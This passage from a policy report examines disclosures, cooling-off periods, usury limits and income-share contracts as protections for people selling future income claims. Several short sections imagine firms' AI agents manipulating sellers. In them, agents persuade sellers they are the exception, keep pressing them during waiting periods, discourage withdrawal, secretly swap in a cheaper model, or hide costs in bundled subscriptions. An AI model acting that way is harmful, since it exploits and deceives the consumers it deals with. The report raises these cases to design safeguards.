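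The same doubt applies to the notices. Wang and Burke point out that people who already understood payday loans had no reason to respond to the notice, so those who stopped borrowing probably learned something. But the comparison with credit cards could also have discouraged people who had no cheaper way to borrow. Bertrand and Morse cite research finding that 62 percent of payday borrowers had been turned down for a credit card.

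The figures on renewals may also have been too pessimistic for Texas, since they came from a 2008 national survey. The regulator's later figures, based on lenders' own reports from 2022, were much better. According to Texas OCCC's *Cost Disclosure*, 5¾ in 10 people with a single-payment loan repaid on time, and only 1 in 10 renewed five or more times or never repaid. The difference shows how much a notice about "people like you" depends on whose records it uses, though it doesn't prove the earlier figures wrong, because the two sets cover different years and kinds of borrower.

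### Why did credit card notices do so little?

The Credit CARD Act of 2009 combined required disclosure with limits on fees. From February 2010, American credit card statements had to show how long it would take to clear the debt by making only minimum payments, and the monthly payment that would clear it in three years. The law also stopped banks from charging customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, it limited most late fees to $25, or $35 for customers who had already paid late recently.

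In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks. They compared consumer credit cards, whose statements had to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years, with small business cards, which the law did not cover. The share of customers paying roughly the three-year amount rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. The notice saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, and possibly nothing, since some of them might otherwise have paid more.

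The fee limits saved customers about $11.9 billion a year, over 200 times as much. People with low credit scores saved the most, 5.3 percent of their average balance each year. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks made up the lost income by raising interest rates or lending less, but they could not rule out that banks recovered up to 61 percent of it.

Much of the saving came from the rule that banks could charge fees for exceeding the credit limit only if customers opted in. Banks usually kept processing these transactions but stopped charging for them. Requiring customers to opt in therefore saved them far more than explaining the cost of their debt did.

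British regulators tried to design a better notice. *Do Nudges Reduce Borrowing and Consumer Confusion in the Credit Card Market?* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials with 183,441 cardholders. The notices had a large coloured chart of how long repayment would take, encouraged people to pay faster, and explained how to set up a larger automatic payment. A typical debt of £1,000 would take 18 years and 6 months to clear with minimum payments, which shrink as the debt does. Continuing to pay the initial £25 a month would clear it in just over 5 years and save more than £750 in interest.

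In the first trial, the notices appeared on monthly statements and had no effect on debt after six months. In the second trial, people who automatically paid the minimum received a letter or email, and 1 or 2 in 100 changed their automatic payment. At two of the three lenders, average debt fell by up to £59 after four months, but the reduction soon disappeared. Some people had made a payment earlier than they otherwise would have.

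In a survey after the trial, 96 percent of respondents who had received no notice and 93 percent of those who had received one underestimated how long it would take to clear a typical debt with minimum payments. Only 2.9 percent of people responded, so these figures may not represent cardholders in general.

Changing the choices people saw had a larger immediate effect. *The semblance of success in nudging consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 40,708 new British cardholders. When the website stopped showing the option to pay the minimum automatically, the share of people who set up these payments fell from 36.9 to 9.6 percent. After six months, the share paying exactly the minimum had fallen by 23 percent, but debt had not fallen significantly.

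Many people had chosen a fixed payment only slightly above the minimum. Others set up no automatic payment and missed more payments, or made smaller manual payments than they would have otherwise. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues think the main reason is that people had no spare money. Half of those whose bank records they could see had run their balance down to roughly zero at some point in the three months before opening the card.

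This may explain why notices worked better for payday loans. A person can decide not to take out another payday loan, but they have to find money to reduce an existing card debt. Someone deciding whether to sell a 30-year claim is more like the payday borrower, because they can refuse. But if they need the money for this week's rent, a notice doesn't give them another way to get it.

### Forecasts for each person

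AI could make it cheap to give every seller a personal forecast of what they will do and what it will cost them. The British notices to people with automatic minimum payments were already personal, but they only showed how long repayment would take under different plans, without a prediction of which plan the person would follow.

A personal forecast would avoid one drawback of average figures. Someone who really is 90 percent likely to buy back their claim should take the contract paying 66, since it is worth 111 to them. If they hear only that one in ten people buy back, they may wrongly take the 100.

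A firm might not want to reveal what it knows, so a regulator would have to check its forecasts against what customers later did. Suppose half of a firm's customers have a 50 percent chance of buying back and the other half have a 10 percent chance. The firm could give everyone a forecast of 30 percent, which would be right on average but would hide the risk from those most likely to lose. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the firm to disclose the forecast it uses to choose customers and set prices.

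For very small claims, a running total might be more useful than a forecast. Someone who sells a claim to 40 for 4 may not think much about it. After 200 such sales, they have received 800 and given up 8,000. The dollar envelope worked similarly, by adding up fees that seemed small individually. But each buyer knows only its own purchases, so the total would have to come from a public register or the user's own agent.

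### When an agent answers the notice or reads it

Firms can try to weaken a notice after regulators have designed it. Credit Slips predicted that payday lenders would tell customers that no credit card company would accept them, or give them a separate reminder card so that they would throw away the envelope carrying the notice. Wang and Burke found no sign that lenders had weakened the effect of Texas's notice in its first six months.

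An AI agent could tailor its response to a disclosure to each customer. If a notice showed that only one in ten sellers bought their claim back, the agent could point to the customer's steady job and suggest that they were the exception. A naive person would be glad to believe it. In the experiment with sponsored books, a warning and a clear label barely reduced the chatbot's influence. Regulators could require firms to show the forecast after the conversation ends and send no further messages until the seller decides. However, Credit Slips argues that American free speech law would prevent a general ban on psychological manipulation.

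A user's agent could make disclosure more effective, because it can read every notice in full and compare the terms with other offers. It would need complete, accurate data in a standard format, but would not benefit from the large coloured charts that regulators design to catch people's attention.

But a user may never see the warning if their agent accepts the offer for them. An agent told to get as much cash as possible tonight might ignore a forecast about next year. For large claims, the law could require the agent to show its user the forecast before accepting. This would slow the sale, but the user would at least know what they were likely to lose. We don't know how much difference such rules would make, because the payday and credit card trials involved no AI agents and the experiment with sponsored books did not test rules like these.

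### Must firms reveal an AI or a personalised price?

Some laws require firms to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI. Since 2019, California has banned firms from using a bot to sell something while misleading people into thinking it is human. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious.

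These rules prevent one kind of deception, but they give the seller of a 30-year claim no information about its value or the seller's own likely behaviour. They also may not make people much harder to persuade, since the readers who chose sponsored books knew they were using a chatbot.

New York has gone further by requiring firms to disclose when they personalise prices. A firm that advertises a price set by an algorithm using a customer's data must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" (Clark Hill, *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*). A retail trade group sued, arguing that this violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025 (Dabo, 2025, *Court rejects retailers bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*). The retailers appealed, and in February 2026 the privacy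 group EPIC filed a brief supporting the law (EPIC, 2026).

It is unclear whether the notice has changed what people buy or pay. The notice doesn't tell them whether their price is higher or lower than other people's, or by how much. A seller offered 100 for a claim would learn more if the buyer had to reveal that it had paid most people 180 for a similar one.

Some governments have moved from disclosure to bans. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would make the state the third to prohibit personalised prices for certain products (Law360, *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*). Seattle enacted a ban in October. On 12 November, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and an exception for genuine discounts (Smalley 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). These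 laws mainly cover what firms charge customers, so a fund that makes personalised offers for people's pensions might argue that the laws don't apply to it.

If only one fund is buying, a ban on personalised offers could help sellers more than a notice would. In the earlier example with two patient sellers and one impatient one, personalised pricing cut the impatient seller's price from 231 to 33. A notice that the price was personalised would not give that seller another buyer.

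## Do waiting periods and rights to withdraw protect people?

A cooling-off rule either delays a deal or lets a person back out of it within a set time. For someone with present bias, its effect depends mostly on whether the cash arrives before or after their final decision. If it arrives afterwards, even a short delay can stop them from selling too cheaply. A right to hand back cash they have already received does little to protect them, and it can even draw them into deals they would otherwise have refused.

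### Why the order matters

Suppose that, in the earlier choice between 100 now and 130 in a year, a person gets the 100 by selling the 130. The table shows what each sum is worth at the moment of decision to someone with a beta of 0.7 who does not otherwise discount the future.

| Arrangement | The 100 | The 130 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide today, cash today | 100 | 91 | Sell |
| Decide today, cash next week | 70 | 91 | Refuse |
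| Hear the offer today, decide next week, cash then | 100 | 91 | Sell |
| Cash today, may return it next week and withdraw | 100 | 91 | Keep the deal |

As before, the person refuses when both payments are still in the future. If they already have the cash, withdrawing means giving up 100 immediately to recover something that feels worth 91. Delaying only the decision changes nothing in this model, because the cash is still available immediately when the wait ends.

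Delaying the cash raises the price without banning the sale. The buyer now has to offer this person at least 130, up from 91. In the 30-year offer, the seller with an ordinary discount rate of 7 percent and a beta of 0.7 would require at least 131 instead of 92. A steadily impatient person who discounts at 12 percent could still sell for 100.

A buyer could try to get around the delay by paying part of the money upfront. With a beta of 0.7, the buyer would have to pay 70 of the 100 immediately to change the person's decision (70 + 0.7 × 30 = 91). A rule could therefore allow a small advance for urgent bills.

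However, a waiting period does not correct a false forecast. Someone who overestimates their chance of buying a claim back will probably still overestimate it a week later.

### Planning to cancel tomorrow

A right to withdraw can harm a naive person if using it takes some effort. Suppose the buyer offers only 85 for the 130. Without a right to withdraw, the person refuses, because the 130 feels worth 91. Now suppose they can withdraw within 14 days by returning the 85 and doing paperwork that is as unpleasant to them as losing 10.

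A naive person sees this as a short-term loan. They get 85 today and expect to withdraw tomorrow by giving up 95, which feels like only 66.5 today, so they sign. The next day, withdrawing would cost them 95 immediately and save them 130 later, which feels like only 91, so they plan to withdraw the day after instead. They keep putting it off until the right expires, and they have then sold 130 for 85. A sophisticated person would foresee this and refuse to sign.

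If withdrawing took no effort, the naive person would actually withdraw, because 85 is less than 91. Easy cancellation therefore prevents this loss, but it does not help someone who sold for 100.

Free trials work similarly, since people often sign up intending to cancel. In the European Commission's review of digital consumer law, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, 90 percent of consumers said that firms had asked for payment details at the start of a free trial, and 29 percent said that their trials often turned into paid subscriptions without their knowing. Forgetting may therefore matter as much as procrastination.

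### How often do people cancel?

Lawmakers introduced cooling-off rules largely to protect people from pushy doorstep salesmen. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) quotes an economic analysis by Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh, who argue that such rules address irrational decisions, a seller's temporary monopoly in the buyer's home, and buyers' lack of information. They say a cooling-off period works if buyers, once away from the sales pressure, go back to judging risks normally before the period ends. Cancellations also give sellers a reason to offer better terms. But if only a few customers cancel, a seller can refund them and keep selling poor products to everyone else.

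Few customers cancel. In 2010, Sovern's assistants called 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of these, 35 percent said no customer ever cancelled within three days, and nearly three-quarters said 2 percent or fewer did. Businesses that agree to answer a survey may treat their customers better than others do, so their customers may have less reason to cancel.

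Telling people about the right to withdraw seems to help. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53 percent said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right in conversation. An AI agent could easily mention it to every customer, but it could also learn to do so in a way that discourages them from withdrawing.

Cooling-off rules may protect people even when few of them cancel. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggests that businesses may be offering better deals because customers can back out. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered his question about cost said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing, so even a small benefit might justify it.

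Another explanation is that people discover the problem too late, as Sovern says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014). A 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, supports this. None of them had used the three-day right, and about 82 percent of the buyers had received their goods after the three days had ended. Most buyers were happy with their purchases, but someone who sells a 30-year claim may not feel the loss for decades.

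People also tend to stick with their choices. Paul Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative was better. About 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. This suggests that a deal should lapse unless the person confirms it.

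### Does waiting change people's minds?

Experiments in *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022) suggest that hearing about an offer a week before deciding affects people's choices, although it has no effect in the beta-delta model.

In one experiment, 122 online workers divided tedious tasks between two one-hour work periods. Putting tasks off usually meant doing more in total. People who chose as soon as they heard the options put about 30 of up to 40 tasks in the first period. Those who heard the options and then waited an hour before choosing put about 35 there.

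Another group chose immediately, but for work that would start an hour later. If present bias explained the effect of waiting, this group should have behaved like the people who waited. But the group put only about one more task in the first period than people who chose and started at once, and this difference could be due to chance. Another group waited an hour without knowing what they would choose, and the wait had no clear effect on their choices. Imas and colleagues conclude that waiting works because people think about the particular decision ahead of them.

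They found a similar effect in a laboratory, where participants could not consult anyone while they waited. They also tested a waiting period with 258 customers of a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Each customer got a coupon worth one bag of flour, plus another bag for every day they kept the coupon, up to five. When customers could use the coupon immediately, 25 percent took the single bag. When they had to wait a day first, 9 percent took the single bag on the first possible day.

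The shop result may overstate the effect of thinking. People who could redeem the coupon immediately were already in the shop, and some may have taken the flour to avoid another trip or because they doubted the shop would honour the coupon later. Imas and colleagues also leave open how long a wait should be, and whether it would work for large sums or lose its effect with repetition.

Together, the model and the experiments support two separate delays, one before a person decides, so that they have time to think, and one after they decide, before the cash arrives.

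### What does the law require?

Most current rules let people withdraw after signing, and few control when the cash arrives.

Since 1974, an FTC rule in the United States has given people three days to cancel most doorstep purchases. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 gives a similar right to many people who borrow against their main home, though not to those borrowing to buy or build it. According to Sovern, the House of Representatives had voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before such a deal, but negotiators in Congress turned this into a right to cancel afterwards. Lenders must generally hold back the money until the three days are over, so the rule correctly puts the time to reconsider before the payment.

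In 2024 the FTC also adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required firms to get clear consent for subscriptions and offer a simple way to cancel them. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains that a federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis. The ruling restored a 1973 rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes that the older rule covers only "prenotification plans", such as book clubs that announce each selection and send it unless the member declines.

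In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking with a request for public comments, due by 13 April (Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026)). Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), from May, describes no further step towards a new rule. The FTC still brings cases under an older law on online subscriptions, and many states have their own rules.

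People who buy online in the European Union usually have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that for subscriptions the period starts when the contract does, even if it begins with a free trial. In the European Commission's review, 69 percent of the consumers consulted had had some technical difficulty cancelling online contracts. Since June 2026, firms have had to provide an online withdrawal function, which William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day (Part 1)* calls a "withdrawal button". The button should reduce the effort that makes naive people procrastinate, but it doesn't make them more willing to give back cash.

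The European Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. Before a free trial became a paid contract, a firm would have to remind the customer and get their active acceptance (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*). A naive person who keeps putting off the decision would pay nothing, whereas today they may go on paying.

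The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also ban manipulative online design by any trader, and let the European Commission fine firms up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some large cross-border breaches. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and that the law would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect people well where AI agents are involved.

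Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for people who buy goods and services. A fund that buys claims from people could argue that it is the customer, so a cooling-off rule for long-term claims would need to cover sellers explicitly.

### How long should a 30-year sale take?

The length of a waiting period should depend on what the person can do during it. A longer contract does not automatically need a longer wait, because no practical waiting period would show someone how a 30-year sale turns out.

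A day between the decision and the payment may be enough to counter present bias. In the Kenyan experiment, people who had to wait until the evening for their money showed almost no bias. Comparing offers takes longer, but it can benefit the seller much more if another buyer would pay 231 instead of 100. One or two weeks would give someone selling a large claim time to collect bids and see an adviser, although no experiment has established the best length for a waiting period.

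Waiting costs most people little. Someone who discounts at 12 percent a year loses less than half a unit by receiving the 100 two weeks later. Waiting costs more for someone whose rent is due today, because a two-week payday loan of 100 typically costs 15.

An emergency exception would help such people, but firms could turn it into a routine waiver. One contractor in Sovern's survey told customers they could waive their right to cancel so that work could start at once. A small advance is safer, as long as the seller can repay it without penalty after deciding against the sale.

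For claims worth only a few coins, a two-week wait would be excessive. The law could instead require buyers to pay for all such claims on one fixed day each month. People could still sell their claims at any time, but they wouldn't get the cash until the next payment day.

### An agent that keeps talking

A doorstep salesman eventually leaves, but an AI agent on someone's phone can keep talking throughout the waiting period. This undermines Rekaiti and Van den Bergh's condition that people get away from the sales pressure. If each daily message had a 5 percent chance of winning over someone who meant to refuse, two weeks of messages would succeed about half the time.

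A quiet period could restore the protection. The firm's agent would explain the offer once and then send nothing until the wait was over, except answers to factual questions. The deal would then lapse unless the person replied to a neutral message to confirm that they still wanted to sell. The cash would arrive at least a day after they confirmed.

Regulators could enforce rules against contact by checking the agent's message records, which is easier than finding out what a salesman said in someone's home. But a firm might keep up the pressure through advertisements or a partner company's agent. The rules also cannot stop the person from reopening the conversation, perhaps on a day when they are short of money.

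A user's agent could make withdrawal almost effortless. The naive person who sold for 85 intended to withdraw the next day, so they would gladly schedule the withdrawal in advance and let their agent carry it out. However, confirmation would be useless if the agent said yes to every follow-up question on its user's behalf. For large claims, the law could require the user to confirm the sale personally.

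### Would regular exit rights do better?

A right to leave during the contract gives people more time to learn, but they may never use it. In Gottlieb and Zhang's model, where leaving takes no effort, this right helps people with strong present bias only in short contracts.

If leaving takes effort, one exit date a year can work better than a right to leave at any time. Suppose a contract costs someone 1 a day, which they pay later, and leaving takes effort worth 10. With a beta of 0.7, leaving today feels like losing 10, while leaving tomorrow feels like losing 0.7 × (10 + 1) = 7.7. A naive person therefore puts off leaving every day and loses 365 in a year. If they can leave on only one day a year, they compare the effort of 10 with another year of payments, which feels like losing about 255, and they leave.

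A right to cancel before a contract renews protects customers only if they remember the date. Laws requiring reminders could help. ECC-Net, a network of European consumer advice centres, reports that French traders must remind customers between one and three months before certain contracts renew. In Italy, it says, a customer who doesn't get a required reminder can leave without penalty after the renewal. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommends varying subscription rules with the type of product and the length of each renewal. That would justify stronger reminders for contracts that renew for years at a time.

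Exit rights can also lead firms to provide worse service. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a customer who pays an AI provider for each successful task and leaves after the first success. The provider then gets one payment whichever model it uses. In one comparison, the better model succeeded 61 percent of the time and the cheaper one 50 percent. The better model cost over three times as much to run, so the provider would earn more by secretly using the cheaper one. Their solution ties the payment to all the evidence of quality gathered by the time the customer leaves. This matters for long-term contracts for continuing work, such as managing a pension.

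Someone who sells a claim for cash and then withdraws has to buy it back. If the buyer of the 30-year claim is allowed to earn the same 8 percent a year whenever the seller withdraws, the buyback price starts at 100 and rises to about 147 after 5 years, 215 after 10 and 464 after 20. This protects the buyer's return, so the buyer has little reason to offer less for the claim at the start.

But the seller with an ordinary discount rate of 7 percent and a beta of 0.7 would never pay to buy the claim back. After 10 years, the claim is worth 258 to them by their long-run preferences, but only 181 when they have to pay 215 immediately. They would agree to the buyback if they could commit to it a month ahead. An exit right for long-term claims should therefore let people commit to a buyback in advance, with an automatic payment on the day, though the seller would still need to have the money by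 then.

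## Do usury limits protect people?

Usury limits cap what lenders can charge, usually as a yearly rate. They make borrowing cheaper for people who can still get a loan, but lenders often then turn away the riskiest borrowers. The limits do little to protect someone selling a 30-year claim, because a rate that looks modest over one year can take almost everything over 30, and a share of future income has no fixed rate to cap.

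### Bentham against Adam Smith

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith supported a limit on interest rates slightly above the going rate for safe loans. He thought that if lenders could charge much more, most of their money would go to spendthrifts and reckless promoters, the only people willing to pay such rates. He expected a limit to leave more money for prudent borrowers.

Jeremy Bentham argued in *Defence of Usury* (1787) that the law should not stop an adult of sound mind, "acting freely, and with his eyes open", from borrowing on any terms they accept. He noted that people could sell their property as cheaply as they liked, so it made little sense to protect them only when they borrowed. Someone who could not borrow might have to sell at a loss, and others would turn to illegal lenders, who charged extra for the risk of punishment.

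Bentham's principle suits a steadily impatient borrower better than a naive one, who does not fully foresee what they will do later. But his remark about sales is a serious objection to any limit that covers only loans, because such a limit could push a person who needs 100 today into selling a long-term claim.

Supporters of limits also point to weak competition. Suppose lending someone 100 costs a lender 10, and the lender charges 30 because the borrower can't borrow elsewhere. A limit of 15 saves the borrower 15. But if the lender's costs are 20, the same limit leaves the borrower without a loan.

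### Who loses credit, and who pays less?

Researchers have studied several recent limits. *Restricting Consumer Credit Access* (Zinman, 2008) compares payday borrowers in Oregon with those in Washington State, which kept its rules. *Price Regulation in Credit Markets* (Cuesta and Sepúlveda, 2019) compares smaller bank loans in Chile, for which the limit fell, with larger ones, for which it did not. *Credit for me but not for thee* (Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, 2023) compares Illinois with Missouri, which has no limit. *High-cost credit* (Financial Conduct Authority, 2017), a review by Britain's financial regulator, examines payday lending before and after the British limit, but its figures also reflect other new rules, such as restrictions on renewing loans.

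| Limit | Lending | Cost to borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2007: about $10 per $100, for at least 31 days | Payday borrowing fell by 26–29 percentage points more than in Washington | From at least $15 for two weeks to at most $10 for a month |
| Chile, 2013–2015: 17–24 points lower, on loans under $8,000 | 19% fewer loans, and 24% fewer to risky borrowers | Interest rates 9% lower |
| Britain, 2015: 0.8% a day, and total cost never above the amount borrowed | Shrank sharply in 2014, then recovered slightly | From over £100 per loan to about £60 |
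| Illinois, 2021: 36% a year, including fees | 38% fewer loans to people with low credit scores, 16% more to people with high ones | Not estimated |

The level of the limit probably explains much of the difference. On a two-week loan of 100, a lender may charge about 11 under the British limit but only 1.40 under the Illinois limit. Many costs of making a loan do not depend on its size, so a low limit affects small loans most. Bolen and colleagues cite an estimate that a lender charging 36 percent breaks even only on loans of about $2,900 or more. If AI agents cut the fixed costs by 90 percent, the break-even size under the same limit would fall to about $290.

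Some lenders moved to safer customers. *Less for You, More for Me* (Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 percent limits in Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota. The riskiest tenth of borrowers had about 15 percent less debt as a result, while the next four tenths had 1 to 11 percent more. Total borrowing barely changed. This resembles what Smith hoped for, except that a low credit score may reflect poverty or bad luck instead of extravagance. The shift towards safer borrowers is not clear within each state separately, perhaps because there is less data.

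Total lending can rise even when risky borrowers get fewer loans. Lenders reported about $1.4 billion of consumer loans in Illinois in 2024, up from just over $1 billion in 2019, according to *The PLPA Is Still Working; But the Predatory Lenders Strike Back!*, a 2026 report from the Woodstock Institute, which supports the state's limit. Inflation accounts for part of the increase. The rest is compatible with fewer loans to risky borrowers, because Bolen and colleagues found that the average loan grew for everyone.

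### Are people worse off without the loans?

Losing access to a loan helps people if the loan would have left them worse off. The evidence on whether losing access helps is mixed, and some of it comes from groups with a stake in the answer.

Zinman used surveys of 400 payday borrowers, conducted around the time the Oregon limit took effect and five months later. The share who were unemployed, said their finances were getting worse or expected them to get worse rose from 28 to 35 percent in Oregon, but fell from 31 to 26 percent in Washington. Some people in Oregon seem to have replaced payday loans with overdrafts and late bills, which can cost more. However, five months is a short time, and a foundation funded by payday lenders paid for the surveys, although it had no editorial control over the paper.

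A trade association surveyed Illinois customers of four online lenders that had left the state. Of the 699 who responded, 39 percent said their finances had worsened since the lenders left, and 11 percent said they had improved. Fewer than 2 percent of the people contacted responded, and those who missed their lender may have been more likely to respond.

Woodstock Institute's *The Predatory Loan Prevention Act is Working* reports much more favourable results. In a poll, more than three-quarters of respondents said they had met their need for cash without cutting back on essentials. The group also estimates that the limit saved people over $600 million a year. But it compared what people paid on high-cost loans in 2019 and 2022, so its estimate of savings includes interest on loans that people could no longer get.

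In Britain, 63 percent of people whom payday lenders had turned down said it was "for the best". About 15 percent took out another credit product, and about a quarter borrowed informally, such as from friends or family. The Financial Conduct Authority found no strong evidence that more people were turning to illegal lenders. Borrowers who still got payday loans defaulted less often than before, but first-time borrowers were still as likely to run into trouble with their other debts.

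In Chakrabarti and colleagues' credit records, which don't rely on survey answers, the riskiest borrowers fell behind on their debts about as often after the limits as before. This suggests that the limits neither helped nor harmed them much, although credit records don't capture problems such as skipped meals.

In a later version of their study, Cuesta and Sepúlveda estimate that, on balance, Chile's lower limit costs borrowers the equivalent of 2.5 percent of average income, but that the same limit would increase welfare in a less competitive market. They infer what a loan is worth from what people will pay for it. Present-biased people will pay more for immediate cash than it is worth by their long-run preferences, so this method may overstate the loss. Allcott and colleagues allowed for present bias in their simulation, and bans on payday loans still left borrowers worse off.

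### Moving the cost elsewhere

A lender can obey a rate limit and raise another price instead. Melzer and Schroeder (2015) found that when limits constrained American car loans, dealers financed the purchases themselves and charged more for the car. Buyers ended up with similar monthly payments.

Illinois tried to deter avoidance with a law that voids loans above the limit and allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation (Financial Services Perspectives, *Illinois Caps Consumer Loans at 36% Rate, Limiting Consumers’ Access to Credit*, 2021). Woodstock Institute says some lenders still charge Illinois borrowers over 100 percent by working with banks in states that have no limit. Pawnbrokers are exempt and can charge up to 240 percent.

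An AI agent could use the car dealers' method with almost any product. For example, it could offer a fair price for someone's pension only if they also buy an overpriced subscription. A limit would need to count everything the person pays under the deal.

### Why a yearly rate fails over 30 years

Under a 36 percent limit, someone who lends 100 may collect up to 136 after one year or, with yearly compounding, about a million after 30 years. The offer of 100 now for 1,000 in 30 years costs only about 8 percent a year, so it falls well below any common limit.

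| Yearly limit | Most a buyer can collect after 30 years for 100 today | Lowest legal price today for 1,000 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 432 | 231 |
| 8% | 1,006 | 99 |
| 10% | 1,745 | 57 |
| 18% | 14,300 | 7 |
| 36% | 1,014,000 | 0.10 |

A two-week payday loan of 100 that costs 15 exceeds every limit in the table, though the borrower loses at most 15 if they repay on time.

The yearly rate is still useful for comparing offers, since a buyer who waits 30 years gives up other investments. But a bad rate costs the seller far more over a long period. Suppose someone with a discount rate of 7 percent sells a claim at a price that discounts it at 17 percent a year. They give up about 9 percent of what the claim is worth to them if it is due in one year, and about 93 percent if it is due in 30 years.

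A useful limit on 30-year claims would have to be close to ordinary long-term interest rates. At 7 percent, the lowest legal price would be 131, which is what the claim is worth to the present-biased seller from the first section, judged by their long-run preferences. But like any minimum price, it would stop impatient people from selling if every buyer needed a return above the limit.

The limit would also have to move with market rates. In Maresca's model, the race to save before advanced AI arrives pushes interest rates above 10 percent. A fixed limit of 7 percent would then end most long-term lending.

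Even a well-chosen rate limit can fail to protect the naive seller who accepts 66 and a buyback right they will probably never use. If they don't use it, the deal costs them about 9.5 percent a year, which most limits allow. Heidhues and Kőszegi's proposed ban on large penalties for small delays targets such mistakes more directly.

### What does a share of income cost?

If a company pays someone 10,000 today for 5 percent of their earnings over the next ten years, the yearly cost depends on how much the person earns.

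| Yearly earnings | Total paid | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 49% |

If the three outcomes are equally likely, the average payments give the company a return of about 23 percent a year. A 36 percent limit would allow the contract if it applied to this average, but if it applied to what each person actually pays, the company would have to collect less from the highest earner.

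The second version weakens the insurance in the contract, even though it sounds more protective. To keep the same average return, the company would have to cut the initial payment from 10,000 to about 7,100. Someone who went on to earn 20,000 a year would still pay 10,000 in total, so their yearly cost would rise from nothing to about 7 percent.

An AI agent that could forecast earnings might offer the contract only to people it expected to earn 100,000. They would pay 49 percent a year for protection they were unlikely to need against low earnings. A regulator could respond by applying the limit to the company's forecast for each customer, if the regulator could check that the company reported the forecast honestly.

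### When is the deal a loan?

Usury laws generally apply only to loans. A deal looks like a loan if the person must repay the money whatever happens, and more like a sale if the company could lose it. English usury law similarly exempted post-obit bonds because the lender was repaid only if the borrower outlived the person he expected to inherit from.

New York courts have a test for whether a merchant cash advance, in which a company buys part of a business's future revenue, is a loan or a sale. In LG Funding v. United Senior Properties (2018), an appeals court considered whether payments fall when revenue falls, whether the contract has a fixed term, and whether the company can still collect if the business goes bankrupt. The income contract above has a fixed term, which favors treating it as a loan. But payments fall with earnings, and the person owes nothing more after ten years even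 if they have paid very little, so a court might well treat it as a sale.

Regulators have sometimes taken a broader view of what counts as a loan. In 2021 the CFPB took action against Better Future Forward, a non-profit that paid for people's education in return for a share of their later income. It had told students that these contracts were not loans, but the CFPB treated them as private student loans. The non-profit therefore had to give students the disclosures required of lenders, but this did not subject it to a federal rate limit. The disputes over home equity contracts are similar, but mostly concern mortgage law.

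A 30-year claim could be a loan or a sale. If the seller must pay the 1,000, the deal is hard to distinguish from a loan. If the seller is selling a payment that someone else owes them, and the buyer bears the risk of not getting it, the deal looks like a sale. Lawmakers could apply the limit to any deal in which a consumer gets cash now and gives up money later, so that firms can't avoid it by choosing one version over the other.

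### Limiting the total or the share

Britain's cap on total cost prevents a debt of 100 from growing into a million, because the borrower never repays more than 200. StepChange (2017), a debt charity, proposed extending the cap to other expensive credit. It works well for short loans, since it stops charges from building up when someone can't repay. But a lender who gets back 200 after lending 100 for 30 years earns only 2.3 percent a year, so few firms would offer long contracts unless the cap rose with the length of the contract.

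A ceiling on total payments suits income contracts better. With a ceiling of twice the initial payment, the person who earns 100,000 a year would stop paying after four years, having paid 20,000 instead of 50,000. Their yearly cost would still be 35 percent, because they would pay so quickly, but they would know from the start the most they could owe. The company would probably offer less money upfront in return.

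A limit on the share of income people can sell protects them from hardship. If nobody could sell more than a tenth of their earnings, everyone would keep at least nine-tenths to live on. But a person could still sell that tenth for far too little. The limit would also have to cover all of a person's contracts together, or they could sell a tenth to each of several buyers. Regulators would therefore need a shared register of contracts.

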